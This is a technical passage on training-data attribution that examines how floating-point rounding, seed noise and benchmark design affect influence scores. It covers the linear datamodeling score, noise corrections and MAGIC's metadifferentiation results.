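Pretrained networks are probably less affected, since they tolerate much larger disturbances. But Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining could make the language model OLMo less stable when it was fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. They had found the same for BERT on some tasks.

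### What this means for influence scores

All of these experiments measured predictions, losses, weights or running time, not influence scores. Their results can still be applied to leave-one-out retraining, because a leave-one-out score is the difference between the outputs of two training runs. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, one-bit changes gave the average test loss on CIFAR-10 a standard deviation of 0.0068, so the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 0.01. To be distinguishable from this noise, the effect of removing one of the 50,000 training images would have to be a change of considerably more than 0.01 in the average loss on all 10,000 test images, which would be extraordinary for a single image.

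The inference is weaker for gradient-based estimators. Rounding noise makes models differ about as much as new seeds do, and apparently no more. K and Søgaard found that checkpoint TracIn scores correlated at around 0.8 between models trained with different seeds. Scores from two runs that differ only in rounding should therefore agree about as well or better, but this is a guess from two separate sets of experiments.

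The main advantage of giving an example zero weight is that the paired runs stay identical until the example first appears. Non-deterministic kernels also remove this advantage, because they make the runs begin to diverge at the first step.

An experimenter can measure how serious this is with one additional run, by training a second time on the full data with the same seed. Any difference between the two models comes from rounding. If they disagree about as much as models with different seeds, the correlation r between paired runs is close to zero, and sharing the seed has not helped.

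Deterministic kernels reduce the result of this control to zero, so methods that study one particular run require them. Training remains just as sensitive to small changes, so the measured effect is repeatable but may still be far from the average over many runs.

### What deterministic training costs

Deterministic operations take longer because groups of threads have to wait their turn to add, or because the library has to use slower kernels. Summers and Dinneen report a slowdown of around 15% for their library, while Zhuang and colleagues found a much wider range. The table shows processor time with deterministic operations as a percentage of the normal time, so 100% would mean no extra time.

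| Processor | Ten standard image networks | Six-layer network with different filter sizes |
|---|---|---|
| P100 (oldest) | 101–211% | 284–746% |
| V100 | 101–185% | 129–241% |
| T4 | 101–196% | 117–196% |

The paper reports an "overhead up to 746%", but the deterministic version took 7.46 times as long, so the overhead was 646%. That case combined the oldest processor with unusually large filters. MobileNet, a network designed for phones, took almost no extra time on any of the three processors. A larger batch had little effect on the relative overhead.

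For language models, most of the slowdown from deterministic training comes from attention. Qiang and colleagues report that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, lowers the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. A better schedule for the additions made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a speed loss of up to 25% for the newer FlashAttention-4. These figures apply to one part of training, so the slowdown for a whole run is smaller. Qiang and colleagues describe the slowdown from the remaining operations as generally minimal, and say that companies increasingly train deterministically as standard practice, partly to diagnose failures.

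Making training deterministic achieves little if the original model and the comparison models run on different types of processor, because the rounding will still differ. Zhuang and colleagues also left out distributed training, in which many processors exchange and add up gradients, so their figures provide little evidence about the largest runs.

### Rounding in a finished model

Rounding also affects inference, the use of a model after training. The weights no longer change, so errors can't build up over thousands of updates as they do in training. When a language model writes text, a tiny change in probabilities can still change which word it picks, and all the text after that word may differ. Influence scores usually concern the loss on a fixed text, where the model picks no words, so rounding during inference adds only a small measurement error to each loss.

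*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that using float32 effectively removes the variation seen with 16-bit formats. With those formats, probabilities varied somewhat more on four processors than on two, and less with larger batches.

The alternative is to use kernels whose results do not depend on the batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, one set of such kernels slows matrix products by about 20%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overall throughput loss of about 61.5% for a first implementation and 34% after further engineering. With such kernels, the language model Qwen3-8B gave identical output in 1,000 repeated runs. The engineers who reduced the loss to 34% also extended the approach to reinforcement learning, where a model trains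 on text it generates, so rounding during inference affects training.

This overhead hardly matters for a leave-one-out experiment, because evaluating a few test examples takes little compute compared with training. Both models should process the test examples in the same batches, on the same type of processor and preferably in float32.

### Losses that are nearly equal

Even with identical kernels, rounding the losses can erase a score. In the invented case from earlier, removing a training example raises the loss by 0.001. Suppose that loss is slightly above 2 and a program rounds it only once, at the end.

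| Format | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 2 | What the program reports for an effect of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.016 | 0 in about 94% of cases, otherwise 0.016 |
| float16 | 0.002 | 0 or 0.002, about equally often |
| float32 | 0.0000002 | 0.001, to within 0.03% |

Whether bfloat16 rounding matters depends on the experiment. If the two runs use different seeds and the training noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.05, rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.0045 to each loss, which raises the total standard deviation to only 0.0502. Averaging over many runs would still recover the effect, because the training noise spreads the losses over several representable numbers.

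With a single deterministic pair, there is no noise to average. If the loss rises from 2.010 to 2.011, bfloat16 stores both values as 2.0156, so the score is exactly zero every time the calculation is repeated. Careful pairing therefore requires more precision than a noisy comparison does.

Converting the final loss to float32 doesn't remove rounding error from earlier calculations in bfloat16. A model's logits, for example, may be around 20, where neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart.

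### Low-precision gradients

Estimators do not subtract one loss from another, but they have their own rounding problems. The figures here and for the curvature below are calculated from the number formats, not measured on influence scores.

Storing a gradient in bfloat16 changes each coordinate by at most 0.4%. In a dot product over millions of coordinates, these errors mostly cancel. Two unrelated gradients with a million coordinates of similar size typically have a cosine of around 0.001, and rounding would usually change it by about 0.2% of that value. Such errors could reorder examples with nearly equal scores, but would rarely move an example into or out of the top of a ranking.

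The running total needs more digits than the stored gradient. If a program keeps the total in bfloat16 and repeatedly adds 1, the total never gets past 256. Matrix hardware usually keeps the total in float32 for this reason, but a program that adds up scores over checkpoints or layers may not.

Rounding error most affects examples that the model has learned well. Their gradients are small, and float16 turns any value below about 0.00000003 into zero unless the program first scales the gradients up. Bfloat16 can represent much smaller values, but it has so few digits that it rounds any probability above about 0.998 to exactly 1. TRAK multiplies each score by 1 − p(z), where p(z) is the probability of the correct label, so in bfloat16 an example with a probability of 0.999 would get a score of zero. Computing this factor by adding up the probabilities of the wrong labels, rather than by subtraction,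 avoids the problem.

### Inverting the curvature

Influence functions are more vulnerable than gradient dot products, because the inverse magnifies exactly those directions in which the curvature is smallest. Consider a network with two weights and this curvature matrix:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 50.0005 | 49.9995 |
| Weight 2 | 49.9995 | 50.0005 |

The curvature is 100 when both weights move together and 0.001 when they move in opposite directions. The inverse therefore multiplies a gradient by 0.01 in the steep direction and by 1,000 in the flat one. Most of the score usually comes from the flat direction, where the curvature is the small difference between 50.0005 and 49.9995.

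In bfloat16 and float16, all four entries round to 50. The flat direction then has a curvature of exactly zero, so the matrix has no inverse. Float32 preserves the small curvature to within about 0.4%, so the score would have an error of about that size. In general, the possible relative error grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, which is 100,000 here.

Damping helps by raising the smallest curvature. With a damping of 0.01, the flat direction has a curvature of 0.011, and the float32 error falls to about 0.03%. But the program has to add the damping in a format precise enough that the damping isn't rounded away. In either 16-bit format, 50.0105 also rounds to 50, so the matrix still has no inverse.

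Rounding may have contributed to the near-zero agreement that K and Søgaard found between influence functions from different runs, but it isn't needed to explain this, since two separately trained networks differ in curvature. Recomputing the scores for one saved model in 64-bit precision would show how much rounding contributes.

For large networks, the full matrix does not fit in memory, so programs often use conjugate gradient, a method that approaches the solution in steps, each building on the rounded results of the last. Shanmugavelu and colleagues cite earlier measurements of this method on a massively parallel computer, where the accumulated error could reach or exceed 20% after six or seven steps, even with 64-bit numbers. Those measurements come from scientific computing, and the error in an influence score will depend on the network's curvature and the damping. Solving twice for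 the same example on the same saved model, with non-deterministic kernels, gives a quick indication of the size of this error.

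## Benchmarks that retrain on random subsets of the data

Researchers usually test attribution methods by training models on random subsets of the data, rather than removing single examples, and checking whether influence scores predict how the models' outputs differ. Changing thousands of examples at once gives a much stronger signal, and the noise-to-signal ratio λ measures how large the noise still is relative to that signal. Vary and colleagues estimated λ for three models.

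### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced the standard measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), along with TRAK. For one test example z′, the calculation has four steps:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, usually half of the dataset.
2. Train R models on each subset with different seeds and average their outputs on z′.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of its members. This sum is the attribution method's prediction for the subset.
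4. Rank the subsets by average output and by prediction, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

The LDS is the average of these correlations over many test examples. A method that always puts the subsets in the right order has an LDS of 1, and one whose predictions are unrelated to the outputs has an LDS of about 0. Only the order matters, so the scores can be on the wrong scale without affecting the LDS. Adding the same constant to every influence score doesn't change it either, because all subsets are the same size.

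The second step uses several seeds because the prediction is meant to match F(S), the average output over all random draws. Noise in single runs can also put the subsets in the wrong order. Park and colleagues used five seeds per subset, which takes five times as much compute as using one seed.

### How much of the variation is noise

Vary and colleagues trained 28,000 models on random halves of three datasets. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, from scratch on CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned pretrained BERT on QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and pretrained GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model output they measured was the log-odds of the correct class for ResNet-9 and BERT, and the loss on a document for GPT-2.

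The last column of the table is 1/(1 + λ), the share of the variance between single runs on different subsets that comes from the data.

| Model and data | Training | Subsets | Seeds per subset | Median λ | Share due to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | From scratch, 24 epochs | 300 | 40 | 3.43 | 23% |
| BERT, QNLI | Fine-tuning, 20 epochs | 400 | 20 | 0.19 | 84% |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | Fine-tuning, 3 epochs | 400 | 20 | 0.39 | 72% |

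For a typical CIFAR-10 image, a new seed changes the output more than a new random half of the training data does. The standard deviation from the seed is about 1.9 times that from the data. These λ values are medians over test examples, so half of the images are even noisier.

The low values for the language models fit the evidence that fine-tuning is more stable than training from scratch. But the three experiments also differ in architecture, task, training length and data augmentation, so they cannot show how much of the gap is due to pretraining.

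The GPT-2 figure also leaves out part of the noise. In that experiment, each seed was used for all 400 subsets. Some seeds raise the loss on a document regardless of the subset, which does not affect the ranking of the subsets, so Vary and colleagues subtracted each seed's average before estimating λ. With a new seed for every run, as in the other two experiments, λ would probably be higher.

### How noise lowers the score

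The effect of noise is easiest to derive for the Pearson correlation. Let G(S) be the method's prediction for subset S and ρ its correlation with F(S). A benchmark measures the correlation of G(S) with F(S) + ε̄, where ε̄ is the average noise of R runs. The noise is unrelated to the prediction, so it leaves the covariance unchanged. It does increase the variance of the outputs, from the signal variance Var F to

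Var F + σ²/R = Var F × (1 + λ/R).

A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the measured value is

ρ / √(1 + λ/R).

The table shows how much of the true correlation remains at the median λ.

| Data | One seed per subset | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48% | 77% | 92% |
| QNLI | 92% | 98% | Over 99% |
| WikiText-2 | 85% | 96% | 99% |

Using more subsets does not reduce this loss in correlation, because the loss depends only on λ and R. With the usual five seeds, the measured correlation on CIFAR-10 is still almost a quarter too low. The loss is about the same for every method tested on the same retrained models, so it hardly affects which method scores highest. It does distort comparisons between benchmarks, because a method could score much lower on CIFAR-10 than on QNLI only because the CIFAR-10 models are noisier.

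The LDS uses Spearman correlations. If predictions and outputs are jointly normal, a Pearson correlation ρ corresponds to a Spearman correlation of (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2), which is at most about 0.02 lower. Vary and colleagues checked this conversion in 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of runs. The average error stayed below 0.006, even though the QNLI and WikiText-2 data were not quite normal.

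Some low LDS values have causes other than training noise. On WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues tested EK-FAC, a version of influence functions that approximates the curvature matrix. Its LDS was 0.464 with influence scores averaged over ten models and outputs averaged over five seeds. Converting this to a Pearson correlation and removing the noise raises it to only about 0.50. The remaining shortfall from 1 must come from errors in the influence scores or from effects that are not additive.

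### Correcting for the noise

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a correction for this problem in 1904, and Vary and colleagues apply it to retrained models. It needs at least two runs per subset. Runs on the same subset differ only because of noise, so their variance, averaged over all subsets, estimates σ². Subtracting σ²/R from the variance of the averaged outputs leaves an estimate of the signal variance. The corrected correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations of the signal and the predictions.

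In an invented case with λ = 3.43, two runs per subset and a signal variance of 1, the averaged outputs have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715. If the measured correlation is 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.30 × √2.715, or 0.49.

Without the correction, an experimenter must divide a fixed number of runs between more seeds, which reduce the noise, and more subsets, which make the correlation more precise. Vary and colleagues show that, with the best split, their upper bound on the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of runs. With the correction and a fixed number of seeds, the error shrinks with the square root. At these rates, halving the error takes eight times as many runs without the correction and four times as many with it.

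In their experiments, the uncorrected scores stopped improving at about the level the formula predicts, while the corrected ones kept improving. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained even after averaging over 20 seeds. They judged both against a reference that used the same correction on other seeds, so the comparison can't reveal an error in the correction. The plateau in the uncorrected scores is better evidence that the noise model is right, because it occurred about where the formula predicts.

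The correction works least well where the noise is greatest, because it subtracts one large, uncertain number from another. The estimated signal variance can come out negative, so Vary and colleagues keep it at or above a quarter of the observed variance. With two seeds, this limit leaves some of the bias for test examples with λ above 6, which probably include some CIFAR-10 images.

The paper's claim of a two- to fivefold reduction in training runs applies to estimating the ordinary five-seed LDS, including its bias, which is a different target. An experimenter may want this score to compare new results with published ones. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise-free correlation and λ from two seeds, then use the formula to calculate what five seeds would have given. At the same accuracy, this took 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer runs than training with all five. If both methods needed the same number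 of subsets, the expected factor would be 2.5.

### Forecasting the score of a larger ensemble

Influence scores also depend on which trained model the method takes its gradients from. The counterpart of λ for this variation is c, the noise variance of the predictions divided by the variance of their average over models. Averaging the scores of E models divides the noise by E. The correlation of a small ensemble of K models therefore gives a forecast for a larger one:

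correlation with E models ≈ correlation with K models × √((1 + c/K)/(1 + c/E)).

To estimate c, the experimenter takes the difference between two models' predictions for every subset. Whatever the models have in common cancels out, so the noise variance is half the variance of this difference. If two models together reach a correlation of 0.30 and c is 2, the forecast for ten models is 0.39, and no ensemble would exceed 0.42.

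Forecasts from two models came within 0.008 of the measured LDS on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. The exception was single-model TRAK on CIFAR-10, where the scores varied so much that Vary and colleagues used five models to estimate c.

The ratio c also applies to individual scores, because each prediction is a sum of scores. If c is 2, two models' scores for the same test example correlate at about 1/(1 + c), or 0.33, across the training examples. K and Søgaard measured this kind of agreement between runs. Anyone running a benchmark with several sets of scores can therefore estimate their stability without training more models, but the LDS doesn't measure it.

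### The bias from too few subsets

Even without training noise, a Spearman correlation from a small number of subsets is too low on average. Its expected value is

((M − 2)ρ + 3τ)/(M + 1),

where ρ is now the true Spearman correlation. The other quantity, τ, is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs of subsets that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For weak correlations in normal data, τ is about two thirds of ρ, and the formula simplifies to ρ × M/(M + 1). Four subsets then give 80% of the true value on average, and 50 subsets give 98%.

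This bias matters because the LDS is an average over many test examples. A correlation from four subsets for a single image has a standard deviation of around 0.6, so it is nearly useless on its own. Averaging over 2,000 images removes most of this random error but none of the bias. Solving the formula for ρ gives the unbiased estimate ((M + 1)ρ̂ − 3τ̂)/(M − 2), where ρ̂ and τ̂ are the measured correlations.

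With this correction, four CIFAR-10 subsets came within 3.2% of the value from all 300, and 32 subsets were as accurate as 96 without it. Each subset's output was an average over 40 runs, so four subsets still required training 160 models. Gains were similar with five runs per subset, although the reference then used the same five runs and contained the same training noise.

### What λ implies for a single example

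We can convert the measured λ into a statement about single examples. This is a calculation, not an experimental result. It assumes that effects add up. Let s be the standard deviation of the single-example effects, a measure of their typical size. With n training examples and random halves, the signal variance is about ns²/4, so λ = 4σ²/(ns²) and

σ/s = √(λn/4).

The last column of the table gives the number of pairs of runs at which an effect of size s equals two standard errors. It comes from the earlier formula for independent seeds, which here simplifies to 2λn.

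| Data | n | Median λ | Noise relative to a typical effect (σ/s) | Pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3.43 | 207 | 343,000 |
| QNLI | 50,000 | 0.19 | 49 | 19,000 |
| WikiText-2 | 4,656 | 0.39 | 21 | About 3,600 |

On QNLI, the choice of subset accounts for 84% of the variance between runs on different subsets, yet the noise from training randomness is still about 49 times the typical effect of one example. A benchmark that retrains on random subsets can therefore have very little noise even when leave-one-out experiments on the same model and data are hopelessly noisy.

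An example with ten times the typical effect needs a hundredth as many pairs, or 190 on QNLI and about 36 on WikiText-2. Sharing seeds would reduce the numbers for CIFAR-10 and QNLI. The WikiText-2 number already includes some of this reduction, because its λ leaves out the shift that a seed causes in all subsets.

These ratios are probably too low, because some of the signal variance comes from interactions between examples, but the calculation attributes it to individual examples. For removals from the full dataset, near-duplicates raise the ratios further.

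Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test on 5,000 MNIST images in *dattri*, a software library for data attribution. For logistic regression, a convex problem, every method they tried did better than chance on both. For a three-layer network, no method predicted leave-one-out results well, even though they trained 5,000 models, each with a different image left out. For the same network, TRAK with 50 models did best on random subsets. Noise alone could produce this contrast. They did not measure λ, but even at QNLI's 0.19, σ would be about 15 times s. With one retrained model per image and independent seeds, a perfect method would then reach a leave-one-out correlation of 0.06.

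Results on random subsets contain some information about single examples. If effects add up, the noise-free Pearson correlation between predicted and actual outputs equals the correlation, across training examples, between the influence scores and the true average effects. This is because errors and effects partly cancel to the same extent in a sum of 25,000 scores. An LDS near 1 would therefore rule out large errors in most of the scores that matter, though not in any particular one.

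Published values are well below 1. By this reasoning, the EK-FAC scores on WikiText-2 correlate at about 0.50 with the effects of single passages, which leaves three quarters of the variance in those effects unexplained. This correlation is fairly close to the 0.36 and 0.40 in Li and colleagues' leave-one-out experiment with GPT-2.

### Small error bars in dattri

Some benchmark results look much more stable than the leave-one-out results. Deng and colleagues repeated their LDS measurements under two conditions, for a three-layer network on MNIST and a ResNet-9 on photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, they computed influence scores from models trained with five different seeds and tested them on the same 50 subsets. In the second, they kept the seed of the scored models fixed and used five separate collections of random subsets. The error bars were small in both conditions, except for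 methods whose LDS was close to zero.

Each error bar is the standard error of a mean of five values, so the standard deviation between seeds is about 2.2 times as large. Each value is an average of correlations over 500 test images, and each correlation summarises the scores of all 5,000 training images. The experiment therefore shows that a method's average quality is reproducible, which is what a benchmark needs.

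Two sets of scores can be equally good without agreeing with each other. Suppose the scores from each of two seeds correlate at 0.3 with the true effects. If both sets contain the same errors, they correlate perfectly with each other. If instead the average over many seeds is exactly right and each seed adds its own independent errors, the two sets correlate at only 0.3², or 0.09. The LDS is 0.3 for both seeds in either case, with a tiny error bar. Correlating the five sets of scores with each other would distinguish the two cases.

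The error bars also don't show the effect of noise in the retrained models. The benchmark trains only one model per subset, so noise lowers the LDS by the full factor of 1/√(1 + λ). The reduction is about the same in every repetition, so the five values can agree closely and all be too low. The 1904 correction can't be applied here because it requires at least two models per subset.

### Agreement across model sizes

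Changing a model's size may be a harsher test than changing the seed, since it usually changes the initial weights too. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether data affects small and large models in the same way. They trained language models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different bodies of text, such as Wikipedia, books and selections of web pages, and measured the loss on six test sets. Training text that gave the largest model a low loss generally did the same for much smaller ones, even a 57-million-parameter model that took 175 times less compute to train. The smallest models matched the largest less well on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

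Replacing Wikipedia with books changes every training example, so the effect on the loss is probably far larger than the noise between seeds. Most of the comparisons also average the loss over a whole test set. For individual test items, agreement was high on most of HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, but lower on SQuAD.

In a second experiment, more closely related to influence scores, Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores from image classifiers of different widths and used them to predict the widest classifier's outputs after it was trained on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the LDS was 0.21 with scores from the widest classifier and 0.19 with scores from classifiers about 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the LDS dropped sharply only when the classifiers were more than 1,000 times smaller.

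Averaging the scores for each width over eight independently trained networks and several checkpoints of each removed most of the variation between seeds. Two sets of scores with LDS values of 0.21 and 0.19 can also disagree widely, for the same reason as in the dattri experiment. However, the training images with the highest and lowest scores for a given test image generally overlapped across sizes, so the extremes of the averaged scores seem fairly stable. A user with only one model cannot average across networks in this way.

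Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low LDS values partly to the randomness of retraining, which they call an irreducible error. The error is irreducible when predicting a single run, but two or more runs per subset make it possible to avoid the loss of correlation. If λ were as high on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, an LDS of 0.21 from one run per subset would correspond to about 0.44 without noise.

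*Small-to-Large Generalization* varied the width of one architecture, while *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* also varied the architecture itself. Its target was a ResNet-9 trained on cats and dogs. TRAK scores from ten networks of the target's own type had an LDS of 0.32. Scores from a similar network with 1.5% as many parameters had an LDS of 0.21, and those from a ResNet-18 with 2.3 times as many had 0.10. Agreement across widths therefore doesn't extend to every network that can do the task.

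The same study tried to bring the small networks closer to one trained target by training them to imitate its outputs. The imitation succeeded, but the LDS hardly changed. Matching a model's outputs may not bring the gradients closer to that model's gradients. The LDS would also probably not reflect an improvement specific to that model, because it tests predictions against other models retrained with different random draws.

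### Scores from untrained networks

The above-chance results from randomly initialised networks are the most surprising evidence of stability, since those scores don't depend on any training run. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* tested scores from untrained networks in two ways besides the LDS. In one test, 10% of the labels in a set of 1,000 examples were wrong, and self-influence ranked the mislabelled examples above the correctly labelled ones more often than chance for TRAK, TracIn and influence functions. In the other, removing the training images with the highest scores changed a small network's predictions on 100 test images more often than removing random training images.

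Beating chance is a low standard, and similarities between images may be enough to meet it. TRAK improves with more untrained networks, which is evidence that its scores are unstable. If every random initialisation gave the same scores, averaging over more of them would make no difference.

For language models, the study replaced the untrained network with GPT-2 before fine-tuning. TRAK scores from this pretrained model had an LDS of 0.182 on WikiText-2, compared with 0.161 for scores from the fine-tuned model. The difference is too small to show that fine-tuning made the scores worse, because another fine-tuned GPT-2 in the same paper had an LDS of 0.169. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the 60% of the training data with the highest scores. The loss was about the same whichever model the scores came from, and lower than with a random 60%.

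Scores from the pretrained model involve no fine-tuning, so they cannot vary between fine-tuning seeds and are perfectly repeatable apart from TRAK's random projection. Even so, their correlation with the outputs, adjusted for noise at a λ of 0.39, would be only about 0.22, which corresponds to 5% of the variance.

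## Experiments that hold the randomness fixed

Benchmarks usually treat variation between seeds as noise and try to average it out. Single-model attribution instead fixes every random draw, and using deterministic kernels also fixes the rounding, so a method could in principle predict the trained model's output exactly.

### One run as a function of data weights

Ilyas and Engstrom give each training example i a weight wᵢ, which multiplies its loss whenever a batch contains it. All the weights are 1 in the original run, and setting one to 0 removes that example. Training is then a chain of updates:

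sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, gₜ(sₜ, w)).

The state sₜ contains the model's parameters and anything the optimiser carries over from earlier steps. The weighted sum of the gradients in batch t is gₜ, and hₜ is the optimiser's update rule. The output f(w) is a number computed from the final state, such as the loss on a test example. MAGIC calculates the derivative of f with respect to every wᵢ in the original run and extrapolates along a straight line. For a set R of removed examples, the prediction is

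f(without R) ≈ f(all data) − Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, summed over the examples in R.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and two training examples, A and B, with losses (θ − 1)²/2 and (θ − 3)²/2. It trains on A, then B, taking one step on each with a step size of 0.1. The first step moves θ to 0.1 and the second moves it to 0.39.

MAGIC finds the derivatives of the final θ by working backwards. The second step moved θ by 0.1 × (3 − 0.1) = 0.29, so the derivative for B is 0.29. The first step moved θ by 0.1, and the second step multiplies any earlier change in θ by 0.9, so the derivative for A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Retraining matches both derivatives, since θ ends 0.09 lower, at 0.30, without A and 0.29 lower, at 0.10, without B. Without both, θ stays at 0, which is 0.39 lower, but the two derivatives add up to only 0.38. Adding the derivatives leaves out the interaction between the two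 examples, and this error tends to grow as more examples are removed.

### What each output costs

In a real network, one backward pass through training gives the derivatives for all the training examples at once. The pass needs the state at every step, in reverse order. Storing every state would take too much memory, so MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which stores a few states and repeats parts of the training to recover the rest. The number of stored states grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In practice, the calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

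MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each output, so explaining the losses on 1,000 test images separately would take as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. The average loss over a whole test set counts as one output, as does the loss on a single test image. For a single test image, MAGIC takes less compute than TRAK or EK-FAC, whose compute requirements hardly depend on the number of test images.

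In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this computation. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can measure any weighted combination of outputs. Their method, SPELL, chooses a small number of combinations and estimates the scores for each output from them. This takes fewer passes but is much less accurate. For 500 CIFAR-10 test images, 50 backward passes gave an LDS of 0.34 and 100 passes gave 0.45, compared with 0.91 for 500 separate passes.

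### How well the predictions match retraining

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same random draws and calculated the LDS. They trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 from scratch and measured the loss on 50 test images. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, on around 300,000 instructions and answers, and measured its loss on 32 questions from MMLU.

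With 1% of the data removed, the best earlier method reached an LDS of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and the earlier methods did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC reached an LDS close to 1 on both. It also predicted the size of the changes in loss, whereas the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude.

Chen, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten seeds. They also fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with four seeds. The table shows MAGIC's results from both papers.

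| Study | Model and data | Share removed | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, instructions | 1% | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.91 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues | Language model, TinyStories | 1% | 0.995 |
| Chen and colleagues | Language model, TinyStories | 5% | 0.996 |

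The results on CIFAR-10 get worse as more data is removed, as expected from a straight-line extrapolation. For the fine-tuned language model, removing 5% of the data is apparently still a small change. In both studies, each set of scores predicts the outcome of retraining with the same seed used to compute them. The small differences across seeds in Chen and colleagues' results therefore show that MAGIC works reliably, but not that the scores from different seeds agree.

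### Where the derivative stops being useful

Jordan's networks differed almost as much after a tiny change to one of their weights as after a change of seed. If training is that sensitive, the derivative still exists, but it describes only extremely small changes in the data weights. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require smooth training. For the language models, they added a constant inside a square root in the Adam optimiser to keep the derivative from becoming extremely large. Another remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as a pretrained model, but the scores then leave out any influence the data had during those steps. In either case, an ordinary model that someone has already trained may not meet the smoothness requirement.

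The ResNet-9 run was also short, with 12 epochs in batches of 1,000 images, or 600 steps. Kwok and colleagues had found that larger batches make training more stable, so these conditions were probably favorable.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried MAGIC on a much longer run in *MathaMAGICal*. They trained a language model with 86 million parameters from scratch for 30,518 steps on a mixture of web text and arithmetic exercises. As the calculation moved backwards through training, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, this compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over the whole run, while the largest number in float32 is about 3 × 10³⁸. At the end, 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers.

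Clipping the derivative during the backward pass kept all the scores finite, but the LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Lee and colleagues describe these values as close to chance, but each was computed from only 12 retrained subsets, so a moderate true correlation is still possible. Clipped scores are also no longer the exact derivative. Adding a larger constant to the optimiser did not help either, because the model then failed to learn arithmetic at all.

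MAGIC worked much better on short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four saved checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model, trained each for another 100 steps, and scored only the data in those steps. They retrained each stretch 48 times with a random 1% of the text blocks removed. MAGIC's median LDS was 0.99 for three of the checkpoints and 0.86 for the fourth, where the model was just beginning to solve the test problems. They also tried the gradient dot product at the starting checkpoint on two of these stretches, and it reached only 0.21 and 0.13.

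For the smaller model, with 256 blocks per batch, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. It was 0.97 to 0.99 over stretches of 25 steps with 512 blocks per batch. Some of the longer stretches also used smaller batches, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of length and batch size.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit for single examples. They left one example out of one training step, repeated the rest of the run unchanged and compared the change in loss with an estimate from the recorded run. Their method follows the updates of the AdamW optimiser but approximates the curvature, so their experiment does not test MAGIC. The table shows the rank correlations at the smallest and largest step sizes they tried.

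| Model and data | Smallest step size | Largest step size |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.67 | 0.28 |

Estimates were also worse for examples used early in training, because the errors had more steps to build up. Errors from rounding and hardware were small by comparison.

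### Scores from one run applied to another

Lee and colleagues also compared MAGIC scores between runs of the smaller model. When runs used different seeds, the correlations between their rankings of the text blocks ranged from 0.00 to 0.08. The top 5% of blocks in one run overlapped with the top 5% in another about as much as expected by chance.

Errors in the scores are unlikely to be the main reason the rankings disagree. In another comparison, four runs used identical text blocks but differed in batch size, optimiser or a constant in the optimiser. Their rankings also hardly agreed, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Yet for three of these configurations, the scores predicted the results of retraining with the same configuration well, with an LDS of 0.84 or more. So the scores were mostly accurate for each run, and the runs responded differently to the same text.

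Agreement between runs was much better for kinds of text. In run after run, worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts appeared among the most helpful 5% of blocks at roughly two to three times their share of the data during learning. They were just as over-represented among the most harmful 5%, so the pattern identifies texts with strong effects but not whether those effects are helpful.

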